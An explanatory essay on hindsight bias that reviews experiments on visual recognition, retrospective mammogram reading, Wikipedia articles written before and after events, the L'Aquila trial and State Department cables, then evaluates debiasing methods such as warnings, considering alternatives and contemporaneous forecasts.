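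It is hard to say whether they are wrong, because nobody knows what another manager would have made of the same application. Psychologists avoid this problem by using pictures that start out unrecognisable and gradually become clear. People who don't know what a picture shows can stop it when they recognise the object, and psychologists can then compare their actual recognition times with the guesses of people who do know.

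Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004), in *The "Saw-It-All-Along" Effect*, showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that gradually cleared, and asked them to identify the faces. Later, people either tried to recall how blurred each face had been when they recognised it, or predicted how blurred it would be when someone else recognised it. In both cases they overestimated the blur, which placed the moment of recognition too early.

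In the same year, Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2004), in *We Saw It All Along*, adapted the method for young children. Their first experiment had 36 children aged three to five and 16 university students. Participants watched line drawings of common objects become clear in 15 one-second steps. For half of the drawings, they named the object as soon as they could. For the other half, they saw the finished drawing first and then said when Ernie, a peer their own age, would recognise the object. They knew that Ernie had neither seen the object nor heard its name. Ernie was a Sesame Street puppet for the children, while the students were only given a description of him.

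The researchers divided the level of distortion at which people thought Ernie would recognise an object by the level at which people without advance knowledge recognised one. A ratio above 1 means people overestimated Ernie's ability to recognise the object. Across the four age groups, the ratio averaged 1.91 for blurred drawings and 1.69 for drawings covered in random grey dots.

For the dots, the level of distortion was the number of randomised points divided by the number of unchanged ones. If people without advance knowledge recognised a boat when half of the points were randomised, a ratio of 1.69 would mean that those who knew about the boat expected Ernie to see it when 63 per cent were randomised.

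These averages give three age groups of children the same weight as one group of adults, so they exaggerate the bias in adults. The children's ratios were about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as the students', which implies that the students' ratios were only about 1.3 for blur and 1.2 for dots. The bias was still larger than chance would explain in every age group.

One weakness of the first experiment is that people judged different objects with and without advance knowledge. They may also have stopped the picture too soon on Ernie's behalf out of impatience, since they had nothing left to identify. The second experiment dealt with both problems. Its 56 participants saw every object twice, the first time without knowing what it was, and the computer paused at eight fixed points to ask what they or Ernie could see. The average ratios were lower, at 1.70 for blur and 1.32 for drawings that gradually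 revealed more of the object, but people still expected Ernie to recognise things earlier than they just had. This time the bias did not clearly decline with age.

Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, gave 194 people three tasks, some with pictures and some with words. Every age group showed the bias on all three tasks, and preschool children and older adults showed more of it than older children and younger adults.

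One explanation of the visual bias is fluency. Knowing that a blur is a fish makes the fish easier to see, and the viewer attributes this ease to the picture. When the sequence was reversed, so that a face started clear and gradually blurred, people marked the point at which they could no longer recognise it. They did not later remember that point as blurrier than it had been. They had known whose face it was from the start, so they had no earlier period of ignorance to forget. The distortion seems to occur when people have to imagine not knowing something they now know.

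The bias also depends on the picture. *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces* (Burgess and Lien, 2022) reports that Giroux and colleagues found a robust bias when people had to recognise an emotion in a blurred face, except when the face was happy. Burgess and Lien examined whether this was related to how hard the emotions were to recognise. If an expression is easy to recognise while the face is still very blurred, a viewer who already knows the expression can't place the moment of recognition much earlier. Knowing the outcome can even make the moment seem later, as it did for the very surprising crashes in the traffic animations.

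A bias about blur can be converted into a shift in dates in the same way as a bias about odds. Suppose the evidence becomes twice as clear every year, and a person who knows the outcome thinks observers needed only 1/1.3 of the clarity they really needed. That person will place the date of recognition too early by ln(1.3)/ln(2) years, or about four and a half months. If the evidence takes ten years to become twice as clear, the shift is almost four years. The 1.3 figure comes from students looking at line drawings, so these calculations only show why slow-growing evidence should be the easiest to misdate.

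### Tumours on earlier scans

As a tumour grows, it really does become easier to see from one scan to the next. Radiologists who know the diagnosis can go back to the earlier scans, and they often find something there. This does not show that anyone could have found it at the time, and some researchers have tested that by giving the same scans to colleagues who do not know the outcome.

In *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, Harvey (1993) had radiologists read 152 earlier mammograms from 73 women whose breast cancer was too small to feel, first without knowing about the cancer and then knowing about it. They saw signs of cancer in 41 per cent of the women on the blind reading and in 75 per cent once they knew. For about a third of the women, knowing the diagnosis made the cancer seem detectable at least one mammogram earlier.

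The informed readers knew where to look, and many of the marks they found were probably early tumours, not imagined ones. The blind reading better shows what a reader would have seen without this help, but it may overestimate it. A radiologist who knows she is in a study probably searches harder than she would in ordinary screening, where nearly all the women are healthy.

AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings* reported similar results from a larger project presented at a radiology conference. Robyn Birdwell and Debra Ikeda of Stanford University reviewed 1,083 breast cancers that a dozen institutions had found by screening between 1994 and 1996. An expert compared earlier and later mammograms for the 493 cancers that had both, and judged that 286 (58 per cent) were visible in retrospect on the earlier images. Five radiologists who did not know the outcome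 then joined the review.

"Visible in retrospect" covers a wide range of findings. In one analysis of 172 cancers, 137 had left only subtle and nonspecific traces on the earlier mammogram, and most of these had looked normal or benign. Most blinded radiologists thought some such traces gave no reason to call a woman back for more tests, and so did reviewers who knew she had cancer. Knowing the outcome let these reviewers find the trace, but it did not make them think their colleagues should have acted on it.

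How strongly a trace suggested cancer at the time depends on how often the same thing appears in healthy women, and a review that starts from cancers leaves those women out. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 women have an early cancer, and a certain kind of faint shadow appears in 60 per cent of the women with cancer and 10 per cent of the others. The shadow will appear in 3 women with cancer and about 100 without, so a radiologist who sees it should put the chance of cancer at about 3 per cent. Someone who later goes through the five cancers will find it in three of them and may well call it a warning sign.

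Likewise, to know whether the warning signs in the new employee's application should have stopped the manager, her superiors would have to look for the same signs in the applications of people who turned out well.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Courts sometimes have to decide when an outcome could have been recognized, and an Italian case shows how hard it is to tell whether hindsight has influenced them. On 31 March 2009, six scientists and an official met in L'Aquila after a series of tremors to discuss whether a major earthquake might follow. They concluded that predicting one was impossible. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. In October 2012, a court found all seven guilty of manslaughter, sentenced them to six years in prison and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros in damages.

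Bernstein and colleagues cite the verdict as a probable case of hindsight bias, in which the court decided that the group should have known more than it did. That is plausible, but the prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the danger carelessly and falsely reassured residents, some of whom stayed indoors when they would otherwise have slept outside, not that the experts had failed to predict the earthquake. A court can judge that charge by what the group knew on 31 March and what it told the public, without assuming that anyone could have seen the earthquake coming. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

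The tremors before the L'Aquila earthquake raise the same difficulty as the shadows on a mammogram. Most series of small tremors die out without a major earthquake. These had raised the chance of a large one somewhat, but it was still small on any given day, so there was no date before the night of the earthquake when people could have recognized that it was coming. After the disaster, the tremors looked like a warning that had lasted for months.

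## How hindsight enters written histories

Most people who know about the L'Aquila earthquake have read accounts by people who already knew that the tremors had ended in disaster. Writers looking back on an event use their knowledge of the outcome to decide what to include. This is often not a mistake, because some true statements about the past can't be made without knowing what happened later.

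### Sentences that need a later event

"The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. The American philosopher Arthur Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. *What did Danto show?* explains that he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records every event as it happens. The Chronicler could write that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a window in May 1618, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because he does not know the future. Even his perfect record would therefore be deficient as history. *Knowledge and Narrative*, a book on historical theory, also treats narrative as a way of knowing the past and pays special attention to these sentences.

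A narrative sentence such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" need not contain any hindsight bias. It is true because of what happened that year and because the fighting lasted until 1648, regardless of how likely a long war was. The Bohemian rebels suffered a crushing defeat in 1620, and if the fighting had stopped there, the events in Prague in 1618 would have begun a two-year revolt. A historian can believe that this nearly happened and still date the start of the war to 1618.

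Bias can enter when a writer moves from a start date ("the war began in 1618") to an inevitability date ("the war became inevitable in 1618"). The writer may then add a recognition date ("the princes of Europe should have seen the war coming in 1618"). To support the second claim, the writer would have to show that events after 1618 could hardly have gone differently. The third would also require showing that the princes had evidence of this at the time. Because all three statements use the same year, a reader can easily miss that the claim has changed. Some stock phrases blur the difference further. For example, because people expect seeds to grow, saying that the seeds of a war were sown in a certain year implies more than that something began then.

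### Wikipedia before and after an event

Testing whether authors drift in this way requires accounts of the same subject from before and after an event. Wikipedia provides them because it stores every earlier version of its articles. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) reports a study she did with Aileen Oeberst and three other psychologists. They chose 33 events with articles in the German Wikipedia and sorted them into six categories: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports events and scientific discoveries. The events included Kosovo's declaration of independence, the nuclear disaster at Fukushima and the evidence for the Higgs boson. For each event, the researchers took the last version of the article from before it happened, the first version that reported the outcome, and the version from eight weeks after the event, which gave them 99 versions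 in total.

The researchers looked for hindsight in three ways. A computer program counted words associated with explaining things, such as "hence", "always" and "should". Ten readers who did not know the research question rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely. They also counted explicit phrases such as "it was not surprising that".

The explicit phrases were rare and did not become more common after the event. The explanatory words made up 3.15 per cent of the text before the event, 3.11 per cent immediately after it and 3.49 per cent eight weeks later. This small rise is weak evidence of bias, because the count included words of doubt, such as "maybe", as well as words of certainty. An article that explains more will also use "hence" more often, even if its explanation is fair.

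The readers' ratings rose only for disasters, and only in the versions from eight weeks later. The versions that first reported a disaster were rated no more suggestive than those from before it. The readers' own hindsight bias is therefore less likely to explain the rise, because they also learned the outcome from the first reports, which did not raise their ratings. The timing also fits causal-model theory, since an article needs time to gain explanations.

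Hindsight can enter an article without a false or slanted sentence, as it did in Wikipedia's article on the Fukushima power plant. According to von der Beck, the later version was more suggestive of the disaster mainly because it added information that was known before the disaster, such as risks of the reactor type. Wikipedia requires authors to use reliable sources, add no theories of their own and write neutrally, and a paragraph on known risks can meet all three requirements. The rules also call for all significant published viewpoints, but once a reactor has failed, hardly anyone will object if the article omits the reasons people had thought it safe.

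However, a more suggestive article isn't necessarily biased. The risks were real, and the earlier article may have been incomplete, so a reader of the later version could justifiably raise her estimate of how dangerous the plant had been. The article would mislead her if it left out equally relevant facts that pointed the other way, or if it led her to think that everyone in 2010 knew about these risks. The ratings measure how strongly a text points to an outcome, so they can't distinguish a better account from a more one-sided one.

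The lack of a rise in the other categories is also hard to interpret, because each had only five or six events and the researchers did not measure whether the public had become biased about them. Wikipedia's rules may have kept hindsight bias out of the articles, or the public may have had little of it. The first explanation is plausible for elections, since psychologists have often found hindsight bias among voters.

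### From the author to the text

To test whether authors pass on their own bias, the same team invented a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. They gave 176 people eleven newspaper reports about it, some reassuring, such as one on its modern construction, and some worrying, such as one on protests by people who thought it unsafe. Half of the conditions included an additional report that the dam had collapsed in 1993 and flooded nearby villages. After reading instructions based on Wikipedia's rules, everyone had 35 to 40 minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article, alone or in a group of three.

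People who knew about the collapse showed hindsight bias in their own judgments, and their articles were also more suggestive of a disaster. Three raters gave these articles an average of 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.92 for the others, a difference of about three-quarters of the typical spread between articles. All the writers had the same background reports, so the difference can't be explained by the informed ones having learned more about the dam's earlier condition. Writing in groups of three made no difference. Group members who all know the outcome apparently don't correct one another's hindsight, though a typical Wikipedia article has far more than three editors.

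The raters did not know which group had written each article, but any article that mentioned the collapse would have told them the outcome and could have influenced their ratings. The researchers also found that people who thought the collapse more likely or more inevitable tended to write more suggestive articles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the informed writers scored higher on both measures, and that alone would produce some correlation. The automatic word count found no difference between the two sets of articles.

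The team suggested that disasters attract hindsight because they are surprising and harmful, so people badly want to know how they could have happened. Official investigations then provide causes that an editor can cite. An editor who thinks that Prince William was always going to marry Kate Middleton will struggle to find a reliable source for that. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) examined how the wish for an explanation, the available causal information and Wikipedia's content policies may each influence the bias. It reported a study of 40 more Wikipedia articles and three experiments, with plans fixed in advance and 720 participants in total. Experiments are useful because the three influences are hard to separate in real articles. A plane crash, for example, makes people badly want an explanation and also leads to an official report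 that supplies one.

Hindsight may distort a history even when its writer does not know what happened. In March 2014, days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared, von der Beck asked 432 people how likely they thought various explanations were. A year later the plane was still missing and no new information had emerged about what had happened on board, but opinion had moved from hijacking towards technical failure. Of the 100 people who answered again, 58 tried to recall their first estimates. They had given technical failure an average of 21 per cent but remembered giving it 41. The other 42 gave their current opinion, which averaged 50 per cent. A favoured theory can therefore distort memory much as a known outcome does, so an early history of an unsolved event may present its writer's current theory as the one people held from the start.

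### From the text to its readers

Readers of a suggestive article often come to see the event as more likely, more inevitable or more foreseeable, although the effect varies from study to study. In one experiment, 135 people who had not heard of the 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric power station in Siberia read about the plant. One group got only general information. A second group also read a short notice that flooding had killed 75 people after pipes burst. A third group read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks after the accident, which raters had earlier judged highly suggestive.

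People who read the article rated the accident as more inevitable than people who read only the short notice (d = 0.62). They also rated it as somewhat more likely and more foreseeable, but these differences could have been due to chance. No group read an equally detailed but balanced account, so the article's one-sidedness may have caused the effect, or any full explanation might have done the same.

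Two further studies used the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which most people already knew about. Von der Beck recruited 446 people from Germany, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, the United States and Vietnam. They read the English Wikipedia article on the plant as it stood either just before the disaster or eight weeks after it. Those who read the later version rated the accident about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and 0.27 points more foreseeable on a 5-point scale. The two groups' ratings of inevitability did not differ.

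In the second study, with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, the later article again raised the Americans' ratings of likelihood and foreseeability. It had no reliable effect on the Vietnamese, who read a translation. They may already have settled on an explanation of the disaster, or the text may have suited Western readers better, but the study could not test either idea.

The Siberian article raised ratings of inevitability most clearly, while the Fukushima article raised ratings of likelihood and foreseeability. The contents of the articles could explain this difference. Information about known risks suggests that somebody should have acted, whereas a detailed list of causes suggests that the accident had to happen. This is a guess, because it rests on only two events. Some of the rise in the likelihood ratings may also have been justified.

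Von der Beck also describes a study by Bryant and Brockway of the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson. Two days after his acquittal, people's estimates of how likely it had been beforehand showed no hindsight bias. A week later, the same people thought it had been significantly more likely than they had first said. News coverage may have supplied the explanations in between, but the researchers did not record what anyone had read or watched, and forgetting could have produced the same change.

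### What people thought important at the time

Historians also use hindsight when they decide which documents matter. Danto argued that nobody, however well informed, can know at the time which events future historians will consider important, because that depends on what happens next. Researchers at Columbia University and Microsoft Research tested this with 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of them for the official documentary record of American foreign policy.

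The researchers gave each cable a score for how important it had seemed at the time, based on 22 markings such as its secrecy level, its urgency and whether it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. When they mixed the historians' choices with an equal number of other cables, the score separated the two groups well. It did much worse on a realistic mixture of roughly 322,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. At its best setting, the score picked out 770 cables, only 17 of which the historians had chosen.

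The researchers then built a stand-in for Danto's Ideal Chronicler, a machine-learning model that also used the cables' subjects and text. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 to predict which documents historians choose. Of the 200 cables it picked for 1979, 27 were among the 168 that historians had chosen, so it still missed 141. One of the chosen cables that it ranked near the bottom was an unclassified administrative message about reviewing a policy against hiring gay people. Its markings were routine, but historians now consider it important as part of the history of gay rights.

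These numbers understate how well contemporaries judged importance. A cable selected by its markings was about 42 times as likely as an average cable to be chosen by the historians, so diplomats did recognise some of what mattered. The historians also print only a sample of the cables on each subject, and 83 of the model's 173 apparent mistakes concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly picked. Diplomats also used secrecy markings to show how sensitive they thought a message was, not to predict its historical importance.

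The study shows how little of the record readers of such a collection see. Historians who knew how things had turned out chose about one cable in 1,130. A reader who finds three warnings of a revolution in the published volume can't tell how many similar warnings came from countries where no revolution followed. The reviewers who looked only at the earlier mammograms of women with cancer had the same problem. The cable study did not measure hindsight bias, since a diplomat could have given a revolution the right probability without knowing which of his cables a historian would later print.

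### Choosing a turning point

A narrative usually needs a moment when things could still have gone the other way, and which moment people choose depends partly on how the events are connected. In a 1987 experiment by Gary Wells, Brian Taylor and John Turtle, people read about a man who sets out for a sale but arrives too late because of a series of mishaps, each causing the next. When people imagined how he might have arrived in time, they tended to remove the first mishap, whichever mishap that was. This makes sense for a causal chain, because the later events would not have happened without the first.

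When several independent events lead to an outcome, people tend to imagine the last one turning out differently. In 1990, Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described a game in which two players each toss a coin and both win money if the coins match. The first player gets heads and the second gets tails. The first result seems fixed by the time of the second toss, so most people found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently. They also expected the second player to feel guiltier, although both tosses contributed equally to the loss.

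Deliberate choices can override both patterns. In 1991, Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo published a study that used a story about a man who gets home too late to save his wife. Several obstacles delay him, but he also stops at a bar for a drink. When imagining a different outcome, people mostly changed his decision to stop, wherever it came in the sequence.

These researchers used short invented stories and asked how an outcome could have been avoided, not when it had become inevitable. Applying their results to written history is therefore an inference. But the wording of a question did influence how experts judged the Cuban missile crisis, and the way a writer connects events could have a similar effect. A historian who sees the Thirty Years War as a chain of consequences may choose the events in Prague in 1618 as its turning point. One who thinks Denmark, Sweden and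 France each made a separate decision to join may choose 1635, when France openly entered the war.

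## Which methods reduce the bias

Psychologists have tested many instructions, exercises and procedures for reducing hindsight bias, known as debiasing methods. Some are meant to change how a person who knows the outcome thinks about it. Others keep the outcome from the person judging, or rely on judgments that people wrote down before it happened.

In most experiments, a method seems to have worked if people who know the outcome give it no higher a probability than people who don't. This test is too weak for estimates of when the outcome became inevitable, because people may give a lower probability only because they have become less confident in general, not because they have recovered the estimate they would have given at the time.

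Suppose a department store closes in 2012, and an uninformed observer would have thought this more and more likely over the preceding decade. Hindsight multiplies the odds by 1.96, the average in Fischhoff's first experiment. A debiasing exercise then makes the informed judge so cautious that he moves all his figures halfway to 50 per cent. These are the chances of closure, in per cent, at the start of each year:

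| Year | Foresight | Hindsight | Hindsight after the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 20 | 33 | 41 |
| 2004 | 50 | 66 | 58 |
| 2007 | 80 | 89 | 69 |
| 2010 | 94 | 97 | 73 |

The exercise halved the bias for 2004, but it increased the error for 2001 and made the figure for 2007 too low. The uninformed observer would have reached 90 per cent late in 2008, while the cautious judge never reaches it and so has no inevitability date at that threshold. Hindsight had also moved the date at which closure became more likely than not about a year and a half too early, to the middle of 2002. The exercise left that date unchanged because it moves estimates towards 50 per cent but never past it. Correcting both this date and the 90 per cent date requires a method that restores the original estimates.

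### Warnings and instructions

The simplest method is to tell people about the bias and ask them to avoid it. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) mention two early attempts to do this, by Fischhoff in 1977 and Wood in 1978, both unsuccessful. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". Pohl and Hell (1996), in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, found that the bias persisted even when people repeated the test after feedback on their performance.

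Warnings also failed in Harley and colleagues' experiment with blurred celebrity faces, where people told about the bias still placed the moment of recognition too early.

A judge might warn a jury to avoid hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river and cause a flood. Among people who did not know whether a flood would follow, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary. Among people who knew there had been a flood, 57 per cent found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 per cent did, so the instruction removed 1 point of a 33-point difference.

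People who agree with the principle behind such a warning may still fail to apply it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's experiment on outcome bias. Participants who said that outcomes should not count when evaluating a medical decision still rated decisions with good outcomes more highly (d = 0.64). Avoiding outcome bias, like avoiding hindsight bias, requires people to set aside an outcome they know.

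One recent experiment suggests otherwise. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 first-year psychology students to read half a page about a young man who had served a sentence for murdering his mother, then rate his risk of reoffending from 0 to 100. Students who read only the case gave an average rating of 57. Those who also read that he had committed a violent offence after his release gave 78. A third group read about the new offence but was told to disregard it because nobody could have known of it at the time. Their average was 64, so the instruction seems to have removed about two-thirds of the rise.

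But each group had fewer than 20 students, so the remaining bias could be anything from slightly below zero to about 18 points. The second group also had no instruction to set the new offence aside, and its members may have treated it as evidence about the man, much as the pump owner treated a failure as evidence about the seal. If so, part of the drop from 78 to 64 came from answering a different question. Fischhoff's first two experiments allow a similar comparison with four texts instead of one, and there the instruction made hardly any difference.

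Weber and colleagues suggest that their instruction worked because it was specific to the task and appeared just when the students had to give a rating. That is possible, but Fischhoff's instruction was also specific to its task. A second experiment with several cases, in which every informed group had to judge what someone could have known at the time, would show whether timing matters.

### Explaining how things could have gone otherwise

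A more demanding method is to have people explain how a different outcome could have come about. Slovic and Fischhoff told people the result of a scientific study, then had them explain how the study could have produced the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Arkes and colleagues tested a similar exercise on 194 neuropsychologists. They all read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated how likely each diagnosis was. Others learned which one was correct and stated the probabilities they would have given without knowing. In both groups, some participants also had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who knew the correct diagnosis, hindsight bias was less common in people who had listed reasons. Roese and Vohs, who call the method "consider-the-opposite", add that some bias remained.

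Explaining how a different outcome could have happened reduces the bias, perhaps because people tend to stop looking once they have found one good explanation, and this task makes them search again. The other outcome need not be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) had people explain hypothetical outcomes of an event, and found that considering any plausible alternative made their judgments less biased. Their experiments were not about hindsight, but the finding is useful for history, where a war may have four possible endings, none of them the opposite of another.

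Roese and Vohs also recommend thinking of other causes that could have led to the same outcome. An accountant auditing a firm might ask which other decisions could have produced the same figures. This may keep her from blaming the wrong decision, but it could also make the figures seem more inevitable, since she knows several ways the firm could have reached them. Imagining other outcomes is probably more useful than imagining other causes for judging when an outcome became inevitable.

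Reviewers disagree about how reliably thinking about alternatives reduces the bias. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, counted 18 questions from five papers and found that it significantly reduced the bias for ten and increased it for two. If it had no effect, chance would produce a significant reduction for about one question in 40, so ten out of 18 is hard to explain as luck, unless many failures went unpublished. The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no significant effect among studies that tried to reduce the bias, but it combined different methods, and an average over them can hide one that works.

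One of the increases came from an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They gave 79 students the passage about the war in Nepal, with either a British or a Gurkha victory as the ending. Some students then had to list two ways in which the other side could have won, and others had to list ten. Finally, all who knew the ending said what chance they would have given the winner without that knowledge. The last column of this table applies the formula for dates, ln(k)/r, to a slow process whose log-odds rise by 0.25 a year:

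| Group | Chance of the winner | Odds relative to the first group (k) | Inevitability date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending unknown | 48.3% | 1 | – |
| Ending known | 58.2% | 1.49 | 1.6 years |
| Ending known, two alternatives | 54.3% | 1.27 | 1.0 year |
| Ending known, ten alternatives | 68.0% | 2.27 | 3.3 years |

Asking for ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias. These students listed almost nine on average and found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues attributed the larger bias to fluency. Within the groups that listed alternatives, students who found the task harder also gave the winner a higher chance of winning.

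The result for two alternatives is less clear than it looks in the table. The average of 54.3 per cent did not differ significantly from the average for students who knew the ending and listed nothing, or from the average for students who did not know the ending. The result is therefore consistent with both no effect and complete removal of the bias. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 56 students, can't settle this because it had no group that knew the ending and listed nothing. Roese and Vohs advise people to stop at two or three alternatives, which avoids the backfire, but this study does not show that two are enough to help.

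The study also cannot show whether the exercise restores the original estimates. Uninformed students put the chance at about 48 per cent, so a student who gave up and wrote 50 would have looked almost unbiased. There is some reason to suspect that the exercise made students less confident, because Arkes and colleagues adapted it from a treatment for overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used that treatment in *Reasons for Confidence*, where they had people write down reasons for and against each answer to a general-knowledge question. A better test for hindsight bias would use outcomes that uninformed people think 15 or 85 per cent likely, because a shift towards 50 would then be visible.

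### Correcting too far

A method that reduces the bias can also overshoot, so that people who know the outcome give it a lower chance than they would have without knowing it. A fixed correction is especially likely to do this. Suppose an editor reads that telling people an ending multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average in Fischhoff's experiment, and she divides the odds in every historian's estimate by 1.96. If the real multiplier was 1.2, the lowest in that experiment, a historian who would have said 50 per cent without knowing the outcome ends up at 38 per cent. If it was 3.5, the highest, the historian ends up at 64 per cent. If the log-odds of the outcome rise by 0.25 a year, the first error makes the inevitability date about two years too late, and the second makes it more than two years too early.

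Imagining alternatives in great detail carries the same risk, since the probabilities people give to the separate parts can add up to too high a total. Very surprising outcomes sometimes reverse the bias even without a debiasing method, and correcting for the usual bias then increases the error.

How far to correct also depends on the question. Returning fully to the 2004 estimate is right for judging what people would have said then, but it overcorrects for judging how likely the store really was to close.

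### Training and expertise

Exercises like these would be more useful if people began to think of alternatives without a prompt after doing a few. *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, a conference abstract by Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues, describes a test of this but gives no results. Participants read short summaries of five psychology studies. The foresight group learned how one group in each study had performed, estimated how the other had done, suggested possible causes, and then saw the real figure. The hindsight group saw both figures at the start and wrote down what they would have guessed. A week later, everyone worked on new studies. The researchers wanted to know whether people would estimate better and think of more causes without a reminder, and whether the foresight group would gain more, since they had seen their own errors.

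*Consideration of Alternative Outcomes of Psychological Studies*, a related project at the University of San Francisco, claims "some evidence for transfer" in its subtitle. The researchers looked for lower confidence as one sign of transfer. Lower confidence would be a good result for overconfident students, but it is ambiguous for the dating of past events, as the department store example shows.

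Long experience in a field might also reduce the bias. Roese and Vohs note that experts may forecast better to begin with, which leaves less room for hindsight to make their forecasts look better, and may remember those forecasts more accurately. The evidence is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's meta-analysis linked expertise with less hindsight bias, but a later one by Guilbault and colleagues, which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no connection.

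Weber and colleagues also gave their case to 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. Their average ratings were 45 without the outcome, 50 with it, and 45 when they were told the outcome but instructed to disregard it. None of the differences was significant, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, these experts are used to having colleagues, lawyers and judges challenge their assessments. About 85 per cent of the experts knew about cognitive biases in forensic work, compared with 37 per cent of the students.

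These groups were also small, so although the experts' estimates rose by only 5 points, their true bias could be as high as about 20. Chance could also explain the gap between the experts' rise and the students'. Even if the gap is real, it may not come from forensic experience, because the experts were also older and better educated than the students. A court should not assume from one case that an experienced witness has no hindsight bias.

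### Taking the outcome off the page

How a researcher presents a question may affect people's answers as much as what they know. In one online experiment, 90 people judged short scenarios with two possible results, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. When the page stated the result, people gave it an average probability of 59 per cent, despite instructions to answer as if they did not know it. When the page did not state it, the average was 50 per cent. When people who had just answered with the result in view saw the same scenario without it and were asked not to use what they had read, their average fell to 49 per cent.

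The second answer was less biased than the first, which should not have happened if people could not help using what they knew. The researchers' explanation is that people treat a question as part of a conversation. If the result is on the page, they assume it is relevant, even when told to ignore it. When it is removed, they infer that a different answer is now appropriate.

But people would also average about 49 per cent if they stopped trying and divided the chances equally between the two results. The participants had read at the start how hindsight judgments typically differ from foresight judgments, so they could guess which way their second answer was supposed to move. As with the two alternatives in the war passage, the data don't show whether people recovered a foresight estimate or only moved their answers toward 50 per cent.

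Two weeks later, 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again, this time with no results shown. They put the outcome at 54 per cent on average if they had given their last answer in the first session without the result in view, and at 63 per cent if they had given it with the result in view. For scenarios they had never seen, the figure was 43 per cent. The last answer people give therefore seems to stay with them, but some bias remained even when they had given that answer without the result in view. People who claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly gave the outcome the highest chance, about 68 per cent, which is a reason to be wary of witnesses who are sure of what they used to think.

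### Seeing where others looked

Wu and colleagues tried to give informed people some of the experience of uninformed ones. They asked 97 people to judge whether blurred photographs contained a human, and asked a separate group of evaluators to estimate what share of the 97 had thought so. After adjusting for the actual answers, evaluators without advance information gave estimates that were 8 percentage points higher for photographs with a human than for those without. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had first read whether a human was present, and 35 points for those who had first seen the clear photograph.

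So how people learn the outcome affects the bias, at least with pictures. Someone who has to know a diagnosis before reviewing a scan would probably be less biased by reading it than by seeing a later scan in which the tumour is obvious.

Wu and colleagues then used eye tracking and found less bias in evaluators whose gaze moved over the picture much as the performers' had. Those evaluators might simply have differed in temperament, so a further experiment showed evaluators where the performers had looked, which reduced the bias. Unlike a request to be careful, this method provides evidence of what uninformed people noticed, so it is more likely to help evaluators judge when those people could have recognised something. Historians have no eye-tracking data, but a reader's pencil marks in a report, or a log showing which files an official opened and when, could serve the same purpose.

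### Forecasts and records from the time

The methods so far are attempts to reconstruct what people thought before they knew the outcome. There is less to reconstruct if they wrote it down at the time. The LessWrong essay recommends writing down predictions in advance as the alternative to instructing juries.

A series of forecasts is much more useful than a single one for establishing when someone came to expect an outcome. Suppose a bank analyst records on the first of every month how likely a client is to default within the year, and writes 40 per cent in January, 70 in February and 92 in March. If the client defaults in June, the bank can see that her estimate passed 90 per cent during February, without relying on her memory after the default.

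A written forecast corrects memory, but it doesn't stop a person from feeling that the outcome was bound to happen. The analyst may look at her forecast of 40 per cent, admit that she wrote it, and conclude that she should have written 80. Her forecast also shows only what she thought. To find out whether her figures are reliable, the bank would have to check, over many forecasts, whether defaults occurred in about nine in ten of the cases where she put the chance at 90 per cent.

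People can also use hindsight to choose among forecasts. If 200 commentators each have a 2 per cent chance of predicting a market crash in any given month for no good reason, about four of them will have predicted the one that happens. A journalist who looks for warnings afterwards will find those four and may decide that the crash was foreseeable. A record of forecasts protects against this only if it includes the ones that failed. The wording also has to be exact, because someone who wrote that a firm "may well" fail can later claim to have meant 30 per cent or 80 per cent. Nobody records forecasts about events that nobody has thought of, so the most surprising events have the fewest recorded forecasts.

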